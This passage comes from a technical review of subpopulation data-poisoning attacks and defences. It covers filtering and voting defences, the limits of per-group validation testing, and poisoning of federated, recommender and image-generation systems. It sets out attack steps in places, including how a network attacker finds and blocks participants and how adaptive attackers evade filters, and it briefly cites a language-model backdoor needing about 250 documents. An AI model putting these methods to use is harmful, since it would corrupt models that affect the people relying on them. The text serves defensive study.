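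Later voting methods improve on this design. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each training example in several classifiers, and *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes related methods that train on random subsets and give probabilistic guarantees. Better voting may bring little further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* argues that, if its conjecture is right, Deep Partition Aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its classifiers learn from as few examples as possible. Larger improvements for rare groups would then have to come from learners that need less data.

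### Recent tests and adaptive attackers

*Like Oil and Water* appears to be the only work from 2025 or 2026 that tests a defence against a subpopulation attack. Most recent studies of filters cover other attacks. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) uses spectral signatures to detect backdoors in models that process computer code.

The closest recent evidence comes from malware detection. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack that makes detectors misclassify a chosen batch of files. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 92% of the time on average in one of the main settings. Filters that deleted the most suspicious 5% of each class lowered the success rate in a few cases, but it barely changed for most combinations of detector and defence. The test measured success on the files the attacker had chosen, not on unseen files of the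 same kind.

The attacker did not adapt to the defence in any of the subpopulation tests. An attacker who expects TRIM or SEVER could add enough poison to outnumber the clean labels, or choose a group whose neighbours already have the wrong label. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that outliers that resemble each other often have a lower loss than the real data. If a filter deletes a fixed number of points, the attacker could add more poisoned points than the developer expects.

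An attacker who first tests the attack on auxiliary data could also run the likely defence in each test and choose a cluster where it fails. TRIM failed completely on one of the four groups reported at α = 2, so an attacker with 100 clusters to choose from might find one quickly.

Partition and vote is the exception, since its guarantee already assumes the worst possible attacker, one who makes every poisoned point change a separate vote. Levine and Feizi assign images to parts by adding up their pixel values, so an attacker could do this by slightly brightening a pixel in each poisoned image to send it to a different part.

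## What validation accuracy can and cannot reveal

A developer who can't filter out the poison can still test the finished model on a validation set, which is labelled data held back from training. Jagielski and colleagues could measure the damage from their attacks because they knew which group to check, had a clean model for comparison and tested on correctly labelled data. A developer may have none of these advantages.

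### Overall accuracy

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 inputs, 100 of which belong to the target group, and a clean model would get 80% of the 10,000 right. If an attack lowers accuracy in the group by 50 percentage points, the model makes 50 more mistakes and overall accuracy falls by 0.5 points, to 79.5%. (This example and the worked examples below are illustrations, not experimental results.)

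Measured accuracy also varies by chance, because the test inputs are a random sample. The typical size of this variation is the standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{10{,}000}} = 0.004,$$

or 0.4 points. A fall of 0.5 points could therefore easily be chance. If the developer investigates only falls of more than two standard errors, the model could fail on every member of a group of 80 without causing an investigation.

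Collateral damage makes an attack easier to notice. When Jagielski and colleagues attacked the small CIFAR-10 network at α = 1, the five worst clusters had average target damage of 32.7% and collateral damage of 1.4%. For a group that makes up 1% of inputs, overall accuracy would fall by

$$0.01 \times 32.7 + 0.99 \times 1.4 \approx 1.7 \text{ points}.$$

About four-fifths of this fall comes from mistakes outside the group. The whole fall is more than four standard errors, so a developer who knew the clean model's accuracy would probably notice it but not realize that one group was the target.

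Without a clean model for comparison, the developer sees only an accuracy of 78.6% and doesn't know that it would have been 80.3% without the poisoning. The standard error shows how precisely the test measures this model's accuracy, not how well the model would have done with clean data. An earlier version of the model is an imperfect reference, because developers often change the data or the settings between versions. If new clean data would have raised accuracy by 2 points, the poisoned model would still look slightly better than the earlier version.

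### Testing each group

Testing the group separately makes the damage much easier to see. With 100 test inputs from the group, the standard error is 4 points, so a fall of 50 points is obvious. With only nine inputs, the standard error rises to about 13 points and the usual formulas become less reliable. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) tested 95% confidence intervals for a different measure of group performance. For groups of ten, the intervals contained the true value only 91.4% of the time.

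Checking many groups causes false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of flagging an unpoisoned group, a developer who checks 100 unpoisoned groups will flag about five. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of groups, so the developer flags a group only if a clean model would do that badly on it at most 0.05% of the time.

The table shows the effect of this correction, assuming that clean accuracy is 80% in every group and that the attack lowers it to 30% in one. The probabilities are exact binomial values.

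| Test inputs in the group | Flag if checking one group | Chance of catching the attack | Flag if checking 100 groups | Chance of catching the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 or fewer right | 90% | 2 or fewer right | 46% |
| 25 | 16 or fewer right | over 99% | 12 or fewer right | 98% |
| 100 | 72 or fewer right | over 99% | 65 or fewer right | over 99% |

Milder damage takes far more data to detect. In simulations, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) detected a 15-point gap in about 95% of runs when the group had 120 members, but in 9% when it had five. It recommends treating a group that is too small to test as unresolved rather than as free of problems.

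*KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for checking clinical models, has a median of 308 test patients per group and a minimum of 30. Reliably detecting a 5-point gap in its fairness measure takes roughly 8,000 patients per group, and none of its 78 groups is that large. But the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a 50-point gap takes about 80 patients per group. Most of the groups are therefore large enough to reveal a severe attack, but not a mild one.

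Combining several attributes quickly produces groups with very few members. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for testing groups, lets users set a minimum group size, so they never check the smallest groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) instead uses a regression model to estimate accuracy for groups with fewer than 25 test inputs. This could miss an attack if the regression relies on patterns across related groups, because the poisoned group may not follow them.

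### Naturally hard groups

Even without poisoning, a model's accuracy varies between groups. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and divided 22,281 test images into 15 clusters. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, partly because the condition was much more common in some than in others. In 11 clusters, accuracy differed significantly from accuracy on the rest of the images.

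This study involved no attack, yet a developer who investigated every significant difference would have to look at most of the clusters. An attack that lowered one cluster's accuracy from 87% to 65% would leave it within the natural range. The income data has the same problem, since the clean model already failed on more than a third of Rose and colleagues' groups.

Checking training labels could help to distinguish a poisoned group from one that is hard for other reasons, such as blurred photographs. If every member of the poisoned group has the same true label and α = 1, half of the group's training labels are wrong. Someone who can recognise the right label would find about ten errors in a random sample of 20 from that group. An unpoisoned group should have far fewer.

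Wrong labels don't prove an attack, because honest annotators also make more mistakes on some groups than on others. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of annotators from one country labelling street signs in another. Correcting the labels would help in either case.

### Poisoned validation data

Group tests can fail if the validation labels come from the same source as the training labels. If a developer collects one pool of data and sets aside a random part for validation, that part will probably contain some of the poisoned data.

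Take a two-class task in which every member of the group has the same true label, and let *a* be the model's true accuracy on the group. The model agrees with the honest labels a share *a* of the time. It agrees with the poisoned labels a share 1 − *a* of the time, because the poisoned points are ordinary members with the opposite label. If the poisoning rate in the validation set is also α, measured accuracy on the group is

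$$\frac{a + \alpha(1-a)}{1+\alpha}.$$

| α in the validation set | Measured accuracy if true accuracy is 80% | Measured accuracy if true accuracy is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 43% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 57% |

At α = 1, every model scores 50% on the group. At α = 2, the damaged model scores higher on the group than the undamaged one, but still well below the 80% it achieves elsewhere, so the developer might investigate or might just conclude that the group is hard. At α = 4, a model that fails on every member would score 80% on the group, the same as elsewhere, so the group would look normal.

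Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in models that learn tasks one after another (*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*). When they corrupted both the training and validation images for one task, validation accuracy looked reasonable, but accuracy on clean test images was much lower. Their attack degraded the images, for instance by blurring them, and left the labels unchanged, so the result supports the general point about shared sources more than it supports the calculation above.

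### Searching for failing groups automatically

A developer also has to know which groups to test. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that tests based on recorded attributes miss failures whose cause nobody recorded. In Bissoto and colleagues' study, accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray, and it varied more across the clusters.

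Slice discovery methods search for failing groups, called slices, without group annotations, but they need a separate validation set with correct labels. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains that deep models often fit their training data almost perfectly, which leaves few training errors to search. The same problem arises with poisoning, because a model that has learned the false labels makes no errors on the poisoned points when scored against those labels.

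Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, Domino, works in three steps:

1. A separate network, trained on pairs of inputs and text, turns each validation input into a list of numbers called an embedding.
2. A mixture model divides the inputs into slices whose members have similar embeddings, similar labels and similar predictions.
3. Domino describes each slice with the phrase whose embedding matches it best.

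In the second step, Domino chooses the slices that maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,\big[P(y_i\mid S_j)\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma},$$

where z_i is the embedding of input i, y_i is its label, ŷ_i is the model's prediction and S_j is slice j. Raising γ gives more weight to labels and predictions, so the slices contain more uniform errors but less similar inputs.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 cases where they knew which group was failing. Domino found the group in 36% of them, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. In some cases, the group failed because 1% to 30% of its labels were wrong. For a group with one true label, 30% corresponds to a poisoning rate of 0.43, slightly below the weakest attack in Jagielski and colleagues' main experiments. Heavier poisoning might make groups easier to find, but nobody appears to have tested slice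 discovery on a subpopulation attack.

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on four datasets, each with two known failing groups. For each group, they took the best-matching slice and counted how many of that slice's ten most typical members belonged to the group. They also measured the group's share of the whole slice. The table gives the results for ordinary neural networks.

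| Dataset | Domino, ten most typical members | Domino, whole slice | k-means, ten most typical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 53% | 5% | 5% |
| CelebA | 61% | 49% | 20% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 75% | 58% | 12% |
| MNIST-Sum (sums of two digits) | 44% | 14% | 5% |

Even these figures overstate what a developer could achieve, because Konforti and colleagues used the known groups to pick the best-matching slice, which a developer can't do. On Waterbirds, even the best-matching slice contained mostly other images. Their own method did much better, with 78–100% of the ten most typical members in the right group. But it doesn't remove the need for annotation, because it requires a special type of model trained with annotations of features such as the parts of a bird.

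The poor results for k-means may not carry over to cluster matching, where the attacker uses k-means to choose the group. A developer who clusters the validation data in the model's own representation might find roughly the same group. For natural failures, however, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this representation usually worked worse than embeddings from other networks. A developer could search both kinds of representation, though this too is untested.

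How well blindspot discovery methods work also depends on the model's other failures. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, trained models with known failures on synthetic images and found that the number of failing groups and the features that defined them both affected the methods' performance. A poisoning attack adds one failing group to those the model already has.

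Someone then has to interpret the slices. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found that people who saw the same slice formed different theories about what was wrong. Even when a description fitted most of the images in a slice, it didn't always identify a kind of image on which the model did badly. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that failing slices in real data have no ground truth, so a developer can't tell how many a search has missed.

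### A trusted validation set

Jagielski and colleagues suggest an annotated validation set as a way around their impossibility result. The effort needed to build one depends on how many groups it must cover and how small a drop in accuracy it must detect.

A developer who knows the groups can detect severe damage with a modest number of labels. According to the earlier table, 25 trusted examples from each of 100 groups, or 2,500 labels in total, would catch a 50-point fall in accuracy 98% of the time. Catching a fall from 80% to 70% with 80% probability would take about 290 examples per group, or 29,000 in total. Finding members of a rare group by random sampling takes many more labels. If the group makes up 0.1% of inputs, the developer would have to label about 25,000 inputs to get 25 members.

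Each label can also take a lot of work to obtain. An annotator can see whether a photograph shows a car, but to label a record in the income data, someone has to find out what the person earns. Group annotations add to the difficulty. Bissoto and colleagues say that collecting detailed patient data takes a lot of time and staff, and that privacy concerns limit what hospitals can record. They cite a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States, which found that fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% reported on age groups.

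Slice discovery could suggest which groups to check, but Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that it may give developers a false sense of security. They recommend using it alongside tests on accurately labelled, representative data. An attacker who knows which groups the developer checks can target a different one, so the developer has a reason to keep the list private.

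## Evidence from federated, recommender and generative systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers that one developer trains on one dataset. Four studies tested attacks on chosen groups in other kinds of systems. In *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) blocked messages between devices that were training a model together. *Spattack* describes a way to promote products to selected users of a recommender system. Rahaman and colleagues changed labels from inside the training software. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) made image generators draw the wrong thing when a prompt named a particular subject.

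| Study | The group | What the attacker controls | Tested on unseen members? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues | One whole class | The network traffic of some participants and, in some tests, a few participants | Yes |
| *Spattack* | Users who have chosen every item on a short list | 0.1–0.2% of participants | No, the target users took part in training |
| Rahaman and colleagues | One of 40 clusters of images | The training software | Yes |
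| Shan and colleagues | Prompts that name one object or style | Some of the images and captions in the training data | Yes, with newly generated images |

Only the last of these attackers has roughly the same powers as the one Jagielski and colleagues assumed, who can do nothing but add training data.

### Federated learning: removing a group's data

In each round of federated learning, a central server sends the current model to a few participants. They train it on their own data and send back their changes, which the server averages. In the attack Severi and colleagues describe, the attacker sits on the network between the server and the participants, for example at a compromised router, and blocks some of these messages. This effectively deletes training data without the attacker having to add any. Severi and colleagues suggest that a government could use such an attack to make a word-prediction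 model fail in a minority language whose speakers mostly live in one region.

The attacker first has to find out who holds the group's data. If the messages are encrypted, the attacker can see who takes part in a round but not what they send. However, anyone can join as an ordinary participant and receive the model after each round. The attack then works as follows:

1. Collect some examples of the target class and measure how much the model's loss on them falls in each round.
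2. Credit that fall to everyone who took part in the round.
3. After 30 rounds, block the participants with the highest average credit, and keep updating the list as training continues.

Severi and colleagues tested this on DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia articles in 14 categories. Of the 60 participants, 15 held articles from the target category. After 30 rounds, about ten of them were among the 15 participants the attacker most suspected of holding such articles. Blocking five suspects reduced accuracy on the category from 53% to 6%, while blocking five participants at random had no effect.

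Severi and colleagues suspect that the model partly forgets a category in rounds where nobody who holds it takes part. With ten participants per round, blocking five of the 15 holders raises the expected share of rounds without a holder from about 4% to 14%. This can't be the whole explanation, because the attack was much weaker on handwritten digits. On the digits, the attacker identified only about five of the 15 holders in the first 30 rounds, and blocking five suspected holders lowered accuracy from 80% to 78%.

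The most striking result in the paper's introduction is a fall in accuracy from 87% to 17% on another DBPedia category, but the attacker in that test could read unencrypted messages. With encryption, accuracy on the category fell to 22%, and overall accuracy fell from 96% to 92%. The category makes up one-fourteenth of the test data, so a 65-point fall there would lower overall accuracy by about 4.6 points. The rounded figures therefore leave little room for damage to the other categories. But a developer could easily check accuracy on each of the 14 categories. Severi and colleagues say the attack could also target groups within a class, though they didn't test this.

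Blocking participants harmed scarce groups most. In the encrypted tests on one of the digits, the number of participants blocked was two-thirds of the number who held that digit. Accuracy on the digit fell by 14 points when nine participants held it, 9 points when 12 did and 4 points when 15 did. Gupta and colleagues found the opposite when they changed labels, with their smallest groups hardly affected. The difference makes sense if neighbouring examples protect a small group from false labels. When the group is a whole class, all its neighbours have other labels, so they make errors more likely once the group's own data are gone.

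Severi and colleagues also combined blocking with poisoning. On DBPedia, the attacker controlled five participants who gave the target category a false label and multiplied their changes to the model by ten. Accuracy fell to 0% in all three categories tested. Clipping, a common defence that limits the size of each participant's changes, didn't help on its own.

Their own defence uses the attacker's method to find the participants who help the group most, then selects them twice as often. Against blocking alone, this raised accuracy on the second DBPedia category from 22% to 97%, compared with 87% without any attack. Together with clipping, it raised accuracy to 95% against the combined attack. However, the server needs its own examples of the group, so it has to know in advance which group to protect.

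### Recommenders: promoting an item to some users

The older users who buy medications and canes are only an illustration in *Spattack*. Its experiments used two film datasets and Steam, a dataset of video game players, and defined the target users by lists of fairly popular items chosen at random. In the film datasets, a target user was someone who had rated all ten films on the list. The Steam list had five games.

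The system is federated, and the attacker controls about two of its 943 users on the smaller film dataset and six of 6,040 on the larger one. These malicious users receive the shared part of the model, including the numbers that represent each item, but can't see other users' private data. They invent one group of imaginary users who like everything on the list and another who like random items. They then send the server changes that move the promoted item towards the first group and away from the second.

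The table shows how many users had the promoted item among their top recommendations. It excludes anyone who had already chosen that item.

| Dataset | Target users, top five | Other users, top five | Other users, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K (films) | 100% | 6.3% | 38.4% |
| MovieLens-1M (films) | 100% | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| Steam (games) | 100% | 6.3% | 57.7% |

The target group on MovieLens-100K appears to have had only seven members. The 6.3% of other users who saw the item in their top five comes to about 59 people, so almost nine in ten of those who saw it there were not targets. The attack reliably reaches the whole group but is much less selective than it appears from the percentages. It is still more selective than some older methods, one of which put the item in everyone's top five on MovieLens-1M.

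The quality of the recommendations hardly changed. On MovieLens-1M, the share of test cases in which the system recommended the correct item among its top ten was 7.83% without the attack and 7.85% with it. A developer who monitors only this figure would not notice the attack. Target damage doesn't apply here, because the harm is an unwanted recommendation rather than a rise in error rate. The model was also trained on the target users' own data, and the experiments don't test whether a new user with the same tastes would see the promoted item.

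One defence did work at these low levels of control. The server took the median of the participants' changes instead of the average, which limits the influence of a few extreme values. This reduced the target users' exposure to zero on both film datasets, but it made the recommendations noticeably worse and stopped working once the attacker controlled 1% or more of the users.

### Compromised training software

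Rahaman and colleagues divided training images into 40 clusters and had the compromised software overwrite the labels of a chosen cluster during the last two passes through the data. They tested the models on unseen images closest to that cluster's centre.

| Dataset | Unseen images in the cluster given the attacker's label | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.8–100% | 0.5–0.6 points |
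| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 98.2–98.9% | 0.4–0.7 points |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 96.2–96.7% | 0.3–0.7 points |

Each range covers three image networks. The ranges in the preprint's text differ slightly from those in its tables, but the failure is near-total in both.

This attacker has several advantages over someone who contributes data. Overwriting labels removes the original ones, so the poison doesn't have to outweigh them. In Gupta and colleagues' relabelling formula, changing all n labels in a group corresponds to an infinite poisoning rate. The attacker also works on the victim's actual training examples, doesn't have to guess the group's size, and can wait until the model has learned everything else.

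Checking the dataset wouldn't reveal the attack either, because the stored labels remain correct. But testing the trained model on trusted examples from the cluster would expose the failure.

The result also helps explain why even the worst CIFAR-10 clusters in Jagielski and colleagues' tests didn't fail completely. Rahaman and colleagues' models could classify a cluster differently from its surroundings with very little collateral damage, which suggests that the remaining unpoisoned labels were important in protecting the earlier clusters. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different clusters and training methods.

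### Image generators: poisoning one concept

A text-to-image model learns from captioned pictures, so the nearest equivalent of a group is the set of prompts that mention one concept, such as "dog". Shan and colleagues attacked prompts for 121 objects and artistic styles. Their simplest attack, which resembles label flipping, pairs captions about dogs with pictures of cats, so the model draws cats when someone asks for a dog.

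They first trained a model from scratch on one million pictures, with an average of 2,260 clean pictures related to each concept. Adding 500 mismatched pairs made the model draw the wrong thing 77% of the time, as measured by a separate image classifier, and 1,000 pairs raised this to 92%. The clean models failed less than 8% of the time. Relative to the average number of clean pictures per concept, these are poisoning rates of about 0.22 and 0.44. In Jagielski and colleagues' main experiments, the worst five clusters lost at most 29 points of accuracy on average at α = 0.5.

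Image generators may therefore be easier to attack, but the difference is smaller than it looks, because the 2,260 clean pictures include pictures of related concepts, such as puppies and wolves for "dog". Fewer captions contain the target word itself, so counting only those pictures would give a higher poisoning rate.

Shan and colleagues also attacked three existing models while updating them with 100,000 new pictures. The original training data contained an average of 986,000 pictures per concept, yet attacks with 750 mismatched pairs succeeded 85% of the time. This may be because a model learns mainly from the new data during an update, so the poison competes with only a small part of the clean data. If the new data had the same mix as the old, they would contain only about 160 clean pictures of each concept, and the poison would outnumber them by more than four to one.

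The full Nightshade attack needs even less poison. It starts with a real picture of a dog and a matching caption, then changes the pixels slightly until the model's image encoder, which turns pictures into numbers, represents the picture much like one of a cat. A person still sees a dog, so checking the captions won't find the poison. With fifty such pictures, the attack succeeded 70–80% of the time. In the main tests the attacker used the same image encoder as the victim, although Shan and colleagues report that the attack transfers well between models.

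### Does the budget depend on the group or the dataset?

When Shan and colleagues added clean pictures related to the target concept, the number of poisoned pictures needed for 90% success rose in proportion, averaging 2% of the related clean pictures. The number needed to attack an image generator therefore depends on how much clean data the target group has. Adding pictures unrelated to dogs should make little difference to an attack on "dog".

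Backdoors differ in this respect. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of very different sizes, probably because ordinary documents rarely contain the trigger.

The number of poisoned examples needed can grow with the group and still be a tiny fraction of the dataset. About 0.1% of the captions in LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, mention dogs. If the 2% figure held at that scale, corrupting "dog" in a model trained from scratch on this collection would take roughly 12,000 poisoned pictures, or 0.002% of the data. This is only a rough guide, because related pictures would raise the number and the experiment used a much smaller model and dataset. Most concepts are rarer than "dog", with more than 92% appearing in fewer than 0.04% of the captions.

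Poisoning one concept also harms a model's output for related concepts. Poisoning "fantasy art" changed the images the model generated for "dragon" and for the name of the fantasy artist Michael Whelan. When Shan and colleagues attacked 250 concepts in one model, the model could no longer produce meaningful images of anything.

The failure is also easy to notice, since anyone who asks for a car and gets a cow can see that something is wrong. Nightshade doesn't need to stay secret after training, because Shan and colleagues propose it as a deterrent that artists and publishers could use against companies that collect their work despite a request not to. A subpopulation attacker who wants the damage to last would have to choose a failure that is harder for users to recognise, such as a wrong prediction about someone's income.

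### Why incident reports are a poor guide

All four studies were laboratory experiments, so they can't show how often these attacks happen in deployed systems. Public reports are also a poor guide, because a successful attack barely changes overall accuracy and the people it harms may not know that the system works better for others. A developer who discovers the failure may blame scarce data or careless labelling.

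If each attack independently had a 1 in 20 chance of being discovered and reported, ten attacks would have a 60% chance of producing no reports (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A lack of reports would therefore be weak evidence that no attacks had taken place. It would be stronger evidence that no attacks like Nightshade had taken place, because every user who types the poisoned word can see the result.
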